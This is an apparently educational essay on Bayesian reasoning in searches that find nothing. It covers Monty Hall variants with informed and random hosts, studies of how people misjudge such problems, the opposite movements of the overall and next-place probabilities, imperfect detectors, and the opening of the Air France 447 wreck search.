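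| Hypothesis | Prior | Posterior if an informed guide opens room 3 | Posterior if the wind opens room 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb in room 1 | 20% | 20% | 25% |
| Bomb in room 2 | 20% | 40% | 25% |
| Bomb in room 3 | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| No bomb (hoax) | 40% | 40% | 50% |

When the wind opens the door, the chance of a bomb somewhere in the building falls from 60% to 50%. When the guide opens it, the chance stays at 60%, because he could have shown you a safe room whether or not there was a bomb. All of room 3's probability goes to room 2, the only room he might have been avoiding.

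The probability concentrates on one room only if the guide was also unable to open yours. If he could open any safe room, including yours, the chance of a bomb is still 60%, but it is split evenly between your room and room 2.

An informed host can therefore make a place look well searched when it isn't. Suppose that there is a 60% chance that a company is storing undeclared waste in one of its ten storerooms, each equally likely. An inspector who picks nine rooms at random and finds them clean can lower the probability of waste to 6/46, or about 13%. If a manager who knows where any waste is picks the nine rooms, the probability stays at 60%, and all of it is now on the tenth room. (This assumes that a manager with nothing to hide would leave out a room at random.)

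Often you won't be sure whether the person knew. If the guide in the three-room puzzle had a probability *q* of knowing where the bomb was, and otherwise opened one of the other two doors at random, the probability that he would show you a safe room 3 is 1/2 if the bomb is in room 1 and (1 + *q*)/2 if it is in room 2. The probability that the bomb is in room 2 is then (1 + *q*)/(2 + *q*), which is 60% if you think he was as likely to know as not.

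### Shortcuts to the right answer

Many explanations of the puzzle avoid likelihoods. Fallis and Lewis collected examples from mathematicians, philosophers and educational websites, and argue that three common explanations reach the right answer by bad reasoning. They test each argument by finding a version of the game in which its premises are still true but its conclusion is false.

The first argument is that your door keeps its 1/3 chance of having the car because the host was not allowed to open it, so you have learned nothing about it. The remaining 2/3 must then be on door 2. But the stumbling host in their version cannot open your door either, and there the chance that your door has the car rises to 1/2.

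A stronger argument adds that you knew in advance that the host would show you a goat, so seeing one can't change the chance that you chose correctly. This doesn't apply to the stumbling host, who might have revealed the car. Its premise does hold for Lazy Monty, who always shows a goat, yet when he opens door 3 the chance that the car is behind your door rises from 1/3 to 1/2. The argument fails because you knew that you would see a goat but not which door he would open.

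The third argument is about long-run results. Sticking wins a third of the time, and switching wins whenever sticking loses, so switching wins two-thirds of the time. This is a good reason to switch if you have to decide before the host opens a door. But the contestant decides afterwards, and the chance of winning by switching can depend on which door the host opened. With priors of 1/3, 2/15 and 8/15 for doors 1, 2 and 3, a contestant who chooses door 1 and always switches wins 2/3 of the time overall, but only 4/9 of the time when the host opens door 3. Fallis and Lewis compare this to betting on a boxing champion who wins most fights but almost always loses when ill. It makes sense to bet on the champion before the medical examination, but not after hearing that the champion has failed it.

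Simulations can mislead in the same way. A simulation that tests whether to switch from door 1 after the host opens door 3 should count only the games in which the player chose door 1 and the host opened door 3.

A defender can reply that these arguments are merely incomplete. The puzzle itself leaves out rules that everyone understands, so an explanation may leave things out too, and under the standard rules your door does keep its 1/3 chance. Fallis and Lewis admit that they can't rule this out, but they give three reasons to doubt it. First, the missing steps are large and hard to supply without Bayes' rule or something equivalent, and an argument that included them would no longer be a shortcut. Second, the wording suggests that the stated reason is enough on its own, as in "he can't open your door, *so* you learn nothing about it". Third, even if the person explaining has worked through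 the missing steps, the audience almost certainly hasn't, and so has no good reason to believe the conclusion.

The missing steps are sometimes short, though. To complete the second argument, it is enough to compare the chance that the host opens door 3 when your door has the car with the chance that he opens it when your door doesn't. Under the standard rules, the chance is 1/2 if your door has the car. If it doesn't, the chance is the average of 1 (car behind door 2) and 0 (car behind door 3), which is also 1/2. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the probability that the car is behind your door stays at 1/3. Fallis and Lewis supply the missing step in the third argument themselves, and they accept the completed argument as a good one. Doors 2 and 3 are alike before the host acts, so if switching is right after he opens one, it is right after he opens the other, and you may as well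 decide in advance. Logically, then, the defence is better than they allow, since a line or two can repair the last two arguments. Their complaint about the audience is stronger, because people who have learned only the short version can't tell when it stops working.

Experts have made this mistake too. Fallis and Lewis cite the mathematician Jason Rosenhouse, who wrote a book on the puzzle and claimed to prove that the host's action never changes the probability of your own door, even when the priors are unequal. But if the priors are 1/3 for your door, 2/15 for door 2 and 8/15 for door 3, the probability of your door rises to 5/9 when the host opens door 3 and falls to 5/21 when he opens door 2. He opens door 3 in 30% of games and door 2 in 70%, so the weighted average of the two posteriors is the prior of 1/3, as it must be.

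### Rosenthal and Pynes

Rosenthal had already criticised the second argument, which he called the "Shaky Solution", and used Monty Fall and Monty Crawl against it. The philosopher Pynes defended it in *If Monty Hall Falls or Crawls*, claiming that Monty Fall is really the same as the original puzzle. In Rosenthal's story, the falling host opens a door other than yours and there is no car behind it. Pynes concluded that the host has no chance of revealing the car, and that switching therefore wins two-thirds of the time. For switching to win half the time, Pynes said, you need a different game, "Monty Fall\*", in which the fall might reveal the car.

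Pynes is right that a stumbling host differs from an informed one because he could reveal the car. If the fall always exposed a goat, switching would win 2/3 of the time. But Rosenthal wrote that the door "just happens not to contain the car", which describes the outcome of one accident and doesn't rule out others. Pynes treats that outcome as a rule for every game. Yet in Pynes's own calculation for Monty Fall\*, the probability of revealing a goat is 1 if you chose the car and 1/2 if you didn't. Those are the figures for a host who falls against one of the two doors you did not choose, which is Rosenthal's game as most readers would understand it.

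A fairer objection to Rosenthal's use of Monty Fall is that it isn't a counterexample to the Shaky Solution. That solution relies on your knowing that the host will show a goat, and you don't know that when the host stumbles. Monty Crawl is a counterexample, because the host always shows a goat and the answer still changes.

The two also disagree about the rule that a host with a choice picks at random. Rosenthal calls it crucial, while Pynes thinks it explains nothing, since always switching wins 2/3 of the time in Monty Crawl too. Pynes is right about that overall figure, which doesn't depend on the host's preferences. But the puzzle asks what to do after a particular door has opened, and the rule is essential to that question. Pynes's own analysis of Monty Crawl supports this, since the contestant there is sometimes certain to win by switching and otherwise has an even chance.

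### How people answer

Most people stick with their first door. Granberg (1999), in *Cross-cultural comparison of responses to the Monty Hall Dilemma*, found this among students in Brazil, China, Sweden and the United States, with no significant difference between the countries. Saenen, Heyvaert and colleagues (2018), in *Why Humans Fail in Solving the Monty Hall Dilemma*, reviewed 26 articles and reported that the share who stick ranges from 79% to 87% across cultures.

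Believing the two remaining doors are equally likely doesn't explain why people tend to stick, since it gives no reason to prefer either door. Saenen and colleagues point to regret as one cause, because people expect to feel worse if they switch and lose than if they stick and lose. In one of the experiments they reviewed, participants switched more often when a computer had made the first choice for them.

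They also found that people overlook the host's knowledge. In one study, participants saw the ordinary puzzle and a version in which the host opens a door only if the contestant has chosen the prize. Those who saw the two side by side gave more correct answers than those who saw them one after the other. Increasing the number of doors also made people switch more often, although many still put the chances at 1/2.

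Wilcox (2024), in *Likelihood neglect bias and the mental simulations approach*, tested whether people go wrong because they don't know the likelihoods or because they know them and don't use them. The participants were American Mechanical Turk workers who said they had not heard of the puzzle, and they could earn a bonus for correct answers. In the first experiment, 50 of them read the puzzle and gave the probability that the host would open door C if the prize was behind door A (their own choice) and if it was behind door B. They then gave the probability that the prize was behind each door. Forty-two gave the correct likelihoods of 50% and 100%, but 40 of those 42 did not rate door B as more probable. None of the 50 gave the right probabilities for the doors, and only four wanted to switch.

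Another 50 people first learned to imagine many repetitions of the game by practising on a four-prisoner version of the Three Prisoners problem. For the Monty Hall problem, this means picturing 30 games, 10 with the prize behind each door. The host opens door C in 5 of the games with the prize behind door A and in all 10 with the prize behind door B. So the prize is behind door B in 10 of the 15 games in which he opens door C. Of the 50 people, 16 (32%) gave the right probabilities and 26 (52%) wanted to switch. The share who gave the right likelihoods but ignored them fell from 80% to 26%. Part of that fall came from more people getting the likelihoods wrong, possibly because the training had tired them.

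Wilcox's experiment is good evidence that people can know the likelihoods and ignore them. We can't tell from it how common this is compared with misunderstanding the rules, because Wilcox excluded anyone who failed questions about which door the host would open. Only 102 of the 196 people who finished passed these checks and were new to the puzzle.

The second experiment tested whether explanations of the original puzzle help with a variant. In the variant, when the host can open either door B or door C, he opens C only 10% of the time. If he opens C, the probability that the prize is behind B is therefore 1/(1 + 0.1), or 10/11. Wilcox assigned 100 new participants to four equal groups. One group saw only the variant, and the others first read the original puzzle with one of three explanations. The first used imagined games, the second listed the possible arrangements and counted the wins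 from switching, and the third moved the opened door's probability to the door the player could switch to.

Nine of the 25 people who had read about imagined games chose the right probabilities for the variant from a list of options, compared with one of 25 in each of the other groups. Of those who had read the other two explanations, 17 and 18 out of 25 gave door B 66%, the answer to the original puzzle. This supports Fallis and Lewis's worry that people apply a shortcut to cases where it fails. But the groups were small, and even with the best explanation, nearly two-thirds of people got the variant wrong.

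Pigeons learned the better strategy more fully than students did when both played repeatedly and saw the results. Herbranson and Schroeder, in *Are Birds Smarter Than Mathematicians*, trained six pigeons to peck at one of three lit keys. A computer then switched off one of the other two keys, never the one that would deliver food, and the pigeon pecked again. The pigeons switched keys on 36% of trials on the first day and 96% on the thirtieth. Six students playing an equivalent game on a touch screen switched on 57% of their first 50 trials and 66% of their last 50, out of 200. When the researchers changed the game so that staying won two-thirds of the time, a new group of pigeons switched on 4% of trials by the fifteenth day, while another six students were still switching on 28% at the end.

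The comparison is unfair to the students, since the first group of pigeons had more than 2,500 trials each. Mazur and Kahlbaugh (2012) got the opposite result in *Choice behavior of pigeons (Columba livia), college students, and preschool children*, where students began to switch on most trials much sooner than pigeons did. A few of the pigeons, students and preschool children came close to switching every time, but most did not. When switching won 90% of the time, all the students and all but one of the pigeons learned to switch on nearly every trial. Mazur and Kahlbaugh suggest that one main reason players struggle in the ordinary game is that they find it hard to tell a two-thirds chance of winning from a one-third chance by experience.

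## Failure after failure: the chance of the next place and the chance of the whole area

When the officers found room 1 empty, the probability of a bomb in room 2 went up and the probability of a bomb in the building went down. Both changes continue if they search more rooms and find nothing. After some failed searches, the *overall probability* is the chance that the threat is anywhere in the search area, and the *next-place probability* is the chance that it is in the place they are about to search. We still assume that the officers never miss a bomb.

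| Rooms found empty | Overall probability (bomb in the building) | Next-place probability (bomb in the next room) | Probability of a hoax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 15% | 40% |
| 1 | 52.9% | 17.6% | 47.1% |
| 2 | 42.9% | 21.4% | 57.1% |
| 3 | 27.3% | 27.3% | 72.7% |

Counting calls shows why the two columns move in opposite directions. Of 100 calls like this one, 40 are hoaxes and 60 involve a bomb, with 15 for each of the four rooms. If the officers reach room 4 without finding anything, they can rule out the 45 calls with a bomb in the first three rooms, which leaves 55. The number of calls with a bomb in the next room is 15 at every door, so its share rises as the total shrinks from 100 to 55. The number with a bomb in any unsearched room falls faster than the total, from 60 to 15, so its share drops.

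A search team should therefore become more wary with each empty room, but less convinced that there is a bomb. At room 4 the risk behind the door is nearly twice what it was at room 1, even though a hoax is now more than twice as probable as a bomb. Officers who relax at that point because the call is probably a hoax are overlooking the higher risk at the next door.

*The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) describes the same pattern in a police hunt for an escaped prisoner and in a morning at the laboratory of the geneticist Raphael Falk. Falk's dean had said he might telephone between 10 and 11. Falk was putting bottles of fruit flies to sleep with ether, a batch at a time, and a call in the middle of an inspection would have let the flies wake up and escape. By half past ten he thought the dean less and less likely to call, yet he was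 more and more nervous about starting another bottle, and both feelings were justified.

### The two formulas

Suppose there are *n* places, all equally probable, and the prior for the threat being in one of them is L₀. The searchers have found *i* places empty. If the threat is in the area, the chance that it is not in any of those *i* places is (*n* − *i*)/*n*. If it is not in the area, they were certain to find nothing. The recipe for Bayes' rule gives two products, L₀(*n* − *i*)/*n* for the area and 1 − L₀ for everything else. Dividing the first by the sum of the two, and multiplying top and bottom by *n*, gives

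overall probability = (*n* − *i*)L₀ ÷ (*n* − *i*L₀)

The *n* − *i* unsearched places are still equally probable, so each has an equal share of this:

next-place probability = L₀ ÷ (*n* − *i*L₀)

If two of the four rooms are empty and the prior is 60%, the denominator is 4 − 1.2 = 2.8. The probability that the threat is in either remaining room is 1.2/2.8, or 42.9%, and the probability that it is in the next room is 0.6/2.8, or 21.4%.

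Each failure subtracts L₀ from the denominator of the next-place probability and leaves the numerator unchanged, so the probability rises, and by a larger step each time. The probability that the threat is not in the area is *n*(1 − L₀) ÷ (*n* − *i*L₀). It has the same denominator and its numerator is also fixed, so it rises too, and the overall probability falls. When only one place is left, that place is the whole remaining area, so the next-place and overall probabilities are equal.

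Falk and colleagues based their experiments on a problem about searching a desk. Your assistant puts your letters in the desk 80% of the time and somewhere else the rest of the time. A letter in the desk is equally likely to be in any of its eight drawers. You search the drawers in order for an important letter. The chance that the letter is in the desk falls from 7/9 after one empty drawer to 2/3 after four and 1/3 after seven. Over the same search, the chance that it is in the next drawer rises from 1/9 to 1/6 and then 1/3.

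Cut the Knot's *Diminishing Hopes* gives a shortcut to these answers that doesn't use Bayes' rule. Each drawer has a 10% chance of holding the letter, so the 20% chance that it is somewhere else can be treated as two extra, locked drawers, making ten in total. After four empty drawers, six remain, and you can open four of them. The letter therefore has a 4/6 chance of being in a drawer you can open and a 1/6 chance of being in the next one. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Belief revision as probability elimination*, uses a similar example about socks in a dresser. After six of the eight drawers turn out to be empty, 40% of the original probability remains, so the next drawer's 10% becomes a 25% chance.

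The number of locked places need not be whole. In general, the possibility that the threat is somewhere else counts as *n*(1 − L₀)/L₀ locked places, which is 2⅔ rooms for the four-room building. After three empty rooms, the chance that the threat is in the fourth is 1 ÷ (1 + 2⅔), or 27.3%, as in the table.

The formulas also apply to waiting, with periods of time instead of places. In the bus problem from the same study, you arrive at a stop with no timetable at 11:30 p.m. Buses are punctual and come every half hour, but only 60% of the routes run this late, and you don't know whether yours does. If it does, the bus is equally likely to come in any of the six five-minute intervals before midnight. After 5, 15 and 25 minutes without a bus, the chance that one will come before midnight falls from 5/9 to 3/7 to 1/5, while the chance that it will come in the next five minutes rises from 1/9 to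 1/7 to 1/5.

The chance that the threat is in the next place is sure to rise only if all the places were equally likely at the start. Suppose the caller had hinted at room 1, so that the officers gave it 30% and each of the other rooms 10%. After finding room 1 empty, they should give room 2 a probability of 10/70, or 14.3%. That is more than room 2's original 10%, but less than half of room 1's 30%. A team that starts with the most likely room may therefore face less danger at the second door than at the first.

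### When the threat is certain to be there

If the prior L₀ is 1, the overall probability stays at 1 however many places turn out to be empty, and the next-place probability is 1 ÷ (*n* − *i*). With six places, that probability rises through 1/6, 1/5, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and 1.

Sherlock Holmes reasons this way in Arthur Conan Doyle's *The Adventure of the Six Napoleons*. A thief on the run has pushed a black pearl into the wet plaster of one of six busts of Napoleon. After a year in prison he tracks the busts down and breaks them to find it. He breaks three without success, and Holmes puts the odds at two to one against the pearl being in the fourth. When only one bust is left, Holmes concludes that the pearl "must be there", buys the bust for ten pounds, smashes it and finds the pearl.

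Falk and colleagues quote D. E. H. Jones, who objected in *New Scientist* in 1966 that a scientist would doubt Holmes's theory and might give it only a 50% chance at the start. Each empty bust would then make the theory less likely, as well as raising the chance that the next bust held the pearl. With L₀ at 50%, the formula gives the last bust a 1/7 chance of holding the pearl, so Holmes would probably have wasted his ten pounds.

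The story offers Holmes some defence. He admits that he was not certain at first that the thief wanted the pearl. The name of a murdered man convinced him, because it linked the busts to a maid suspected of stealing the pearl. Such evidence can raise the overall probability while the empty busts lower it. The thief's behaviour was also evidence, since he would not have kept breaking busts if he had already found the pearl.

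### Dr Fischer's bomb party

The risk at the next place rises with each failure, but that doesn't mean whoever searches first is safest. In Graham Greene's 1980 novel *Doctor Fischer of Geneva or The Bomb Party*, Dr Fischer, who despises his rich guests, shows six of them a barrel containing six Christmas crackers. He says that five each contain a cheque for two million Swiss francs and the sixth contains a bomb that will kill whoever pulls it. One guest runs to the barrel ahead of the others, and the narrator supposes she may have calculated that the odds would never be so good again. Another, too frightened to take his turn, wishes he had gone earlier.

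Ayton and McClelland (1987), in *The Despicable Doctor Fischer's (Bayesian) Bomb Party*, worked out the risk for each place in the queue. If the bomb is certainly there, the first guest has a 1/6 chance of drawing it. If the first guest survives, which has a 5/6 chance, the second guest's risk is 1/5. Before anyone draws, the second guest's risk is therefore 5/6 × 1/5 = 1/6, the same as everyone else's.

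Dr Fischer also hints that the bomb may be a joke. Suppose the guests put the chance that it is real at 1/2.

| Guest | Chance that nobody has drawn the bomb yet | Chance that the bomb is real, if nobody has drawn it | Risk of this draw, if nobody has drawn it | Risk seen from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1/2 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| 2nd | 11/12 | 5/11 | 1/11 | 1/12 |
| 3rd | 10/12 | 4/10 | 1/10 | 1/12 |
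| 4th | 9/12 | 3/9 | 1/9 | 1/12 |
| 5th | 8/12 | 2/8 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 6th | 7/12 | 1/7 | 1/7 | 1/12 |

The third column gives the overall probability and the fourth gives the next-place probability. Multiplying the second column by the fourth gives 1/12 in every row. Ayton and McClelland explain this by imagining a long series of parties, half of them hoaxes. In twelve typical parties, six have no bomb, and in the other six the bomb goes off once at each position in the queue, so each position is fatal at one party in twelve. The last guest faces a 1/7 risk if everyone before has survived, but at five parties in twelve the bomb has already gone off and the last guest is safe. Falk and colleagues add that the risk would clearly be equal if all six guests took a cracker at random and pulled together, and that taking turns doesn't change this.

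The same is true of the four rooms. Before the search, the officers have a 15% chance of finding the bomb in room 4, the same as in room 1. They have a 55% chance of reaching room 4 without finding the bomb, and if they do, a 27.3% chance of finding it there, and 55% × 27.3% = 15%.

So the frightened guest is right that his risk has gone up since the party began, but wrong to think that an earlier turn would have been safer. This assumes that everyone has to draw. If guests may leave, a late turn is better, because a guest who has seen the bomb go off can safely collect a cheque, and one who hasn't can go home.

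Ayton (2011), in *The Bomb Party Probability Illusion*, asked 77 psychology undergraduates which position gave the best chance of survival. Only 23% answered that all positions were equal, while 48% chose the first and 19% the last. Some who preferred to go last said they would refuse to pull a cracker if the bomb had not gone off by their turn. To rule that out, Ayton told another 70 students that Dr Fischer would shoot anyone who tried to run away. Of these, 33% gave the right answer, but 41% still thought it was safest to go first.

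Ayton also tried presenting the problem as a record of many parties. Students chose which of six graphs would best match the number of guests killed in each position, and 11% chose the one with equal bars. The share who answered that all positions were equal rose from 26% before they looked at the graphs to 30% after. This method often helps people with probabilities, but the improvement here was much smaller than one would hope.

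One explanation Ayton suggests is that students pictured six parties at which no bomb had gone off yet, the first with six crackers left, the second with five, and so on. If so, they correctly judged the risk of the next draw, but that wasn't the question they were asked.

### Searching without crossing places off

In all these examples the searchers never go back to a place they have ruled out. Suppose instead that a forgetful officer picks one of the four rooms at random each time and may return to one he has already checked. Falk and colleagues give the examples of a drunk man who keeps trying the same keys and a professor who forgets which drawers she has opened. If there is a bomb in the building, each try has a 3/4 chance of missing it because the officer picked the wrong room. The chance of *i* failures in a row is then (3/4)ⁱ. For *n* places,

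overall probability = L₀(1 − 1/*n*)ⁱ ÷ [L₀(1 − 1/*n*)ⁱ + 1 − L₀]

and the next-place probability is this divided by *n*.

| Failed tries | Overall probability | Next-place probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 15% |
| 1 | 52.9% | 13.2% |
| 2 | 45.8% | 11.4% |
| 3 | 38.8% | 9.7% |
| 4 | 32.2% | 8.0% |

Both probabilities now fall with each failure. A hoax becomes more probable, and the next room always has a quarter of the overall probability because the officer is always choosing among four rooms. The overall probability falls more slowly than in an orderly search and never reaches zero, because he might have missed the same room every time. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) uses the same formula, with any fixed chance of success in place of 1/*n*, for software agents that search old records for a detail that may not be there.

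The same distinction determines whether your hope of a bus in the next few minutes should rise or fall as you wait. In the bus problem the bus is punctual, so each interval that passes without it is ruled out. Falk and colleagues contrast this with Poisson Motor Services, a joke company invented by Ennis, whose buses come at random and match the advertised interval only on average. Suppose one comes every 30 minutes on average and there is a 60% chance that the route is still running. If no bus comes, the chance of one in the next five minutes falls from 9.2% at 11:30 to 6.1% at 11:55. With the punctual bus, it rises from 10% to 20% over the same wait.

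If the threat is certain to exist and nothing is ruled out, neither probability changes. Greene wrote that as a young man he played Russian roulette with one bullet in a six-chambered revolver, spinning the chambers before each turn. His risk was 1/6 each time, however many turns he had survived.

### How people answer the desk and bus problems

Falk and colleagues gave these problems to 61 students in Massachusetts, 36 psychology undergraduates and 25 students in their last year of high school. Each student answered one question about the desk and one about the bus. One of the two was about the overall probability and the other about the next drawer or the next five minutes. One asked for numbers after each stage of the search, and the other asked only whether the probability had gone up, down or stayed the same.

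Of the 61 students, 35 said the overall probability falls and 27 said the next-place probability rises. Only 12 got both directions right, and none gave a correct set of three numbers for any problem. In a pilot study with 42 law students in Jerusalem, which used problems about an escaped prisoner and a forgetful professor, eight got both directions right.

Two-thirds of the answers (81 of 122) came from holding one probability constant. Of these, 43 kept the overall probability constant. A student who does this leaves the chance that the letter is in the desk at 80%, so after seven empty drawers the last one has an 80% chance of holding it. The other 38 kept the probability of each place constant. Each unopened drawer then stays at 10%, and the chance for the whole desk falls to 70%, 40% and 10% after one, four and seven empty drawers. Thirteen students switched between these two methods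 from one problem to the other.

When a searched drawer was empty, students should have shared its ten percentage points among the other drawers and "somewhere else" in proportion to their probabilities. Those who kept the desk at 80% gave all ten points to the other drawers, and those who kept each unopened drawer at 10% gave them all to "somewhere else". Keeping the desk at 80% would be right if the assistant knew where the letter was and opened seven drawers he knew to be empty, like the guide in the bomb version of the Monty Hall problem.

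Falk and colleagues think that many students saw the probability as a fixed property of the desk, like its colour or size. One wrote that the probability was "80%, and that's it!", and another compared the desk to a lottery, in which your chance of winning is the same however often you play. Jaynes called this error the Mind Projection Fallacy. The students had all taken some introductory statistics, which may have made the error worse. Such courses teach that past tosses don't affect a coin's next toss, and students may have applied this to the desk, where each empty drawer does give you information. The students' comments support this explanation, but it may not account for every constant answer, because keeping a number fixed also makes the arithmetic easier.

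Other students ignored the stated prior. In seventeen answers they assumed that the letter or the bus was certain to come, and in ten that every chance was fifty-fifty.

Another student, who was preparing to enter the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, solved both problems by treating the 20% chance that the letter was not in the desk as two extra "locations". Falk and colleagues turned this idea into a new version of the problem. In it, the assistant always puts letters in the desk, which has ten equally likely drawers, but drawers 9 and 10 are locked and the assistant has gone home with the keys. A drawing showed all ten drawers.

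Of 54 students in Massachusetts, 18 solved the new version. Of 109 students in Jerusalem, 44% gave the correct overall probabilities and 67% the correct next-drawer probabilities. Everyone who got the overall probabilities right also got the next drawer right. The next drawer is easier because its probability is always one divided by the number of remaining drawers. The comparison between the two versions was not controlled, since different students answered them at different times. Still, chance is an unlikely explanation for the improvement, because roughly 30 of the original 61 students had to give numbers for the desk and none succeeded.

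Fox and Levav propose in *Partition–Edit–Count* that people typically divide the possibilities into interchangeable cases, strike out those that the evidence eliminates and count the rest. This fits the success of the locked drawers, because counting gives the right answer when all ten drawers are included. Counting only eight gives the next drawer a chance of 1/7 after one empty drawer, 1/4 after four and 1 after seven, and some students in the original study gave those answers. Counting also gives the wrong answer of 1/2 in the Monty Hall problem, and Falk and colleagues warn that their student's method would fail there.

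Students who had learned to solve the desk problem could not solve the bus problem when they tried it immediately afterwards. None of the 54 students in one group or the 109 in another got it right, although 68 of the 109 had just solved the matching desk question.

Falk and colleagues suggest that this is because the locked drawers are the same sort of thing as the unlocked ones, while the 40% of routes that have stopped running are not periods of time. The two problems would match if you imagined a bus that is certain to come between 11:30 and 12:20 and tourists who give up at midnight, so that the 40% becomes four more five-minute intervals. The researchers guessed that students would transfer the method more easily to the bomb party, where the extra places could be six more crackers kept back for another party, but they did not test this.

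People have the same trouble with a simpler bus problem, which *Waiting for the bus* (Teigen and Keren, 2007) presented in 16 versions. The bus leaves early on 10% of days and comes more than ten minutes late on another 10%. Fred arrives on time and waits ten minutes without seeing it. The chance that he will still catch it is 50%, because his wait rules out the 80% of days when the bus comes on time or up to ten minutes late, and the two remaining possibilities were equally probable to begin with. Most people answered 10% or 90%.

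Teigen and Keren call this a reversed base-rate fallacy, because people kept to the general figures and ignored what Fred had learned by waiting. In the better-known fallacy, people ignore how common something is in general and look only at the case in front of them. The two popular answers also match the two constant answers to the desk problem. Before Fred began to wait, there was a 90% chance that he had not missed the bus and a 10% chance that it would be more than ten minutes late, and people gave one of those figures without adjusting it for the ten minutes he had waited.

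## How much a failed search is worth when the search can miss

Officers sometimes miss a bomb because it is well hidden or looks like something harmless. The *detection probability* is the chance that a search finds the threat if the threat is in the place searched. So far we have assumed it is 100%, so one look could rule a room out. When it is lower, a room keeps some of its probability after officers search it and find nothing.

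Bayes' rule works the same way as before, and the likelihood of each hypothesis is the chance that the search would fail if that hypothesis were true. Suppose the officers search room 1 and have an 80% chance of finding a bomb that is there, so they miss one bomb in five.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of finding nothing in room 1 | Prior × chance | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room 1 | 15% | 0.2 | 3% | 3.4% |
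| Rooms 2, 3 and 4 (each) | 15% | 1 | 15% | 17.0% |
| No bomb (hoax) | 40% | 1 | 40% | 45.5% |
| Total | 100% | | 88% | 100% |

In general, if the place searched had probability *p* and the detection probability was *d*, then

posterior for that place = *p*(1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *pd*)

and the probability of every other hypothesis grows by the factor 1 ÷ (1 − *pd*). With *d* at 1, this is the rule for a perfect search. With *d* at 0, nothing changes, because the officers might as well not have looked.

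The product *pd* is the chance, before the search, of finding the threat. For room 1 it is 15% × 80%, or 12%. Search-and-rescue planners also multiply the probability that an area contains the missing person by the probability of detecting someone there, and they call the result the probability of success.

If the officers search all four rooms once and find nothing, each room's product is 3%, and the chance of a bomb in the building falls to 12/52, or 23%. It is still that high because they started at 60%. Officers who started at 5% would end at about 1% after the same search.

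### When the detector can also give false alarms

Some detectors react when there is nothing to find. The *false-alarm probability* is the chance that a search reports a threat where there is none. Cassady gives the rule for a negative result in a paper on radar, *Bayesian Analysis of Target Detection with Enhanced Receiver Operating Characteristic* (Cassady, 2019). It multiplies the odds of a threat by

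(1 − detection probability) ÷ (1 − false-alarm probability)

Suppose a dog trained to smell explosives walks through the whole building. It barks 80% of the time if there is a bomb and 10% of the time if there isn't. If it stays quiet, the odds of a bomb fall from 3:2 to 1:3, a factor of 0.2/0.9, or 2/9, and the probability is now 25%. A dog that never barked when there was no bomb would have lowered it to 23%. False alarms weaken a quiet result because they make the dog less likely to stay quiet when there is no bomb. A dog that barked 80% of the time with or without a bomb would give no information.

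Many detectors have an adjustable threshold, and raising it can make alarms more reliable but silence less so. At one of Cassady's settings, a radar detects 80% of targets and gives a false alarm 35% of the time when there is no target. At a higher threshold, it detects 50% and gives a false alarm 8% of the time. If the chance of a target is 50% beforehand, the higher threshold raises the share of alarms that are real from 70% to 86%, but it also raises the chance that a target is present when the radar is silent from 24% to 35%. That second change matters more to anyone who uses a detector to declare a place clear.

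If several readings are independent, each alarm multiplies the odds of a threat by the detection probability divided by the false-alarm probability. Each silence multiplies the odds by the probability of silence when there is a threat divided by the probability of silence when there isn't. The order of the readings doesn't matter. For the dog, a bark multiplies the odds by 8. If a second dog with the same record then stays quiet, the two results multiply the odds by 8 × 2/9, or about 1.8, so a bomb is still more probable than before either dog arrived.

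### Searching the same place twice

Suppose the officers search room 1 again and find nothing. If the second search is independent of the first and also has a 20% chance of missing a bomb in the room, the chance that both searches miss it is 4%. The probability that the bomb is in room 1 then falls from 3.4% to 0.7%.

But suppose the officers missed the bomb because their method cannot see that kind of device. They would miss it again however often they looked, so the second search changes nothing and room 1 stays at 3.4%. An 80% detection probability can therefore describe quite different searches:

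| Why one search misses one bomb in five | Chance of missing the bomb twice | Room 1 after two failed searches |
|---|---|---|
| Bad luck, independent each time | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 0.7% |
| The method cannot see one bomb in five and always finds the rest | 0.2 | 3.4% |
| The method cannot see one bomb in ten and misses one in nine of the rest by bad luck | 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)² = 0.11 | 1.9% |

In the mixed case, the probability that the bomb is in room 1 never falls below about 1.7%, however many times the officers search it, because the bomb could be a kind that the method cannot detect. If the bomb is in room 1 and the officers have missed it once, there is an even chance that it is a kind they cannot detect, so a second search has a 44% chance of finding it, compared with 80% for the first. A different method, such as a dog after a visual search, helps more than a second look because it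 is less likely to fail for the same reason.

Distance can also be a shared cause of failure. Ristic and Skvortsov (2019), in *Intermittent Information-Driven Search for Underwater Targets*, simulated a drone that lands on the sea and listens for a target below. They divided the sea into 10,000 cells, and the chance of hearing a target fell with distance, to about 5% at the edge of the drone's range. After one silent reading, the probability of a target in the cells around the drone was close to zero. A false detection in the next cell raised that cell's probability, and six more silent readings brought it back down. Further readings from the same spot added less and less information, because the drone had already checked the nearby cells and could hear almost nothing from those further away, so it had to move. It failed to find the target in time in only three of 1,000 simulated searches.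 Some of the others took very long because the drone missed the target on its first visit and had to search the same areas again.

In Ristic and Skvortsov's map, unlike the list of rooms, each cell has its own probability of containing a target, starting at 50%, and failing to detect a target in one cell does not raise the probability of the others. A failed search of one place raises the probability of the others only if finding the threat in one place would rule out the rest, as it would in the bomb example.

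### Air France flight 447

Air France flight 447 crashed in the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. After a year of failed searches, France's air accident investigator, the BEA, asked a team of search analysts to work out where the wreck probably was. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team did it.

The plane had sent its position by satellite every ten minutes, along with other messages. The messages stopped about four minutes after the last position, and the BEA concluded from the silence that the plane had crashed within 40 nautical miles (74 km) of that point. This gave a circle of about 17,000 square kilometres. Stone and colleagues put all the probability inside it and mixed their prior from three scenarios:

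- With a weight of 0.35, the wreck was equally likely to be anywhere in the circle.
- With a weight of 0.35, it was close to the last position. In nine earlier accidents in which an airliner lost control at cruising height, every plane came down within 20 nautical miles of where the emergency began.
- With a weight of 0.3, it was where the bodies had drifted from. The analysts took the places where ships had recovered bodies and ran the winds and currents backwards to the time of the crash. They gave this scenario less weight because nobody knew the currents well, and the calculated crash sites spread far beyond the circle.

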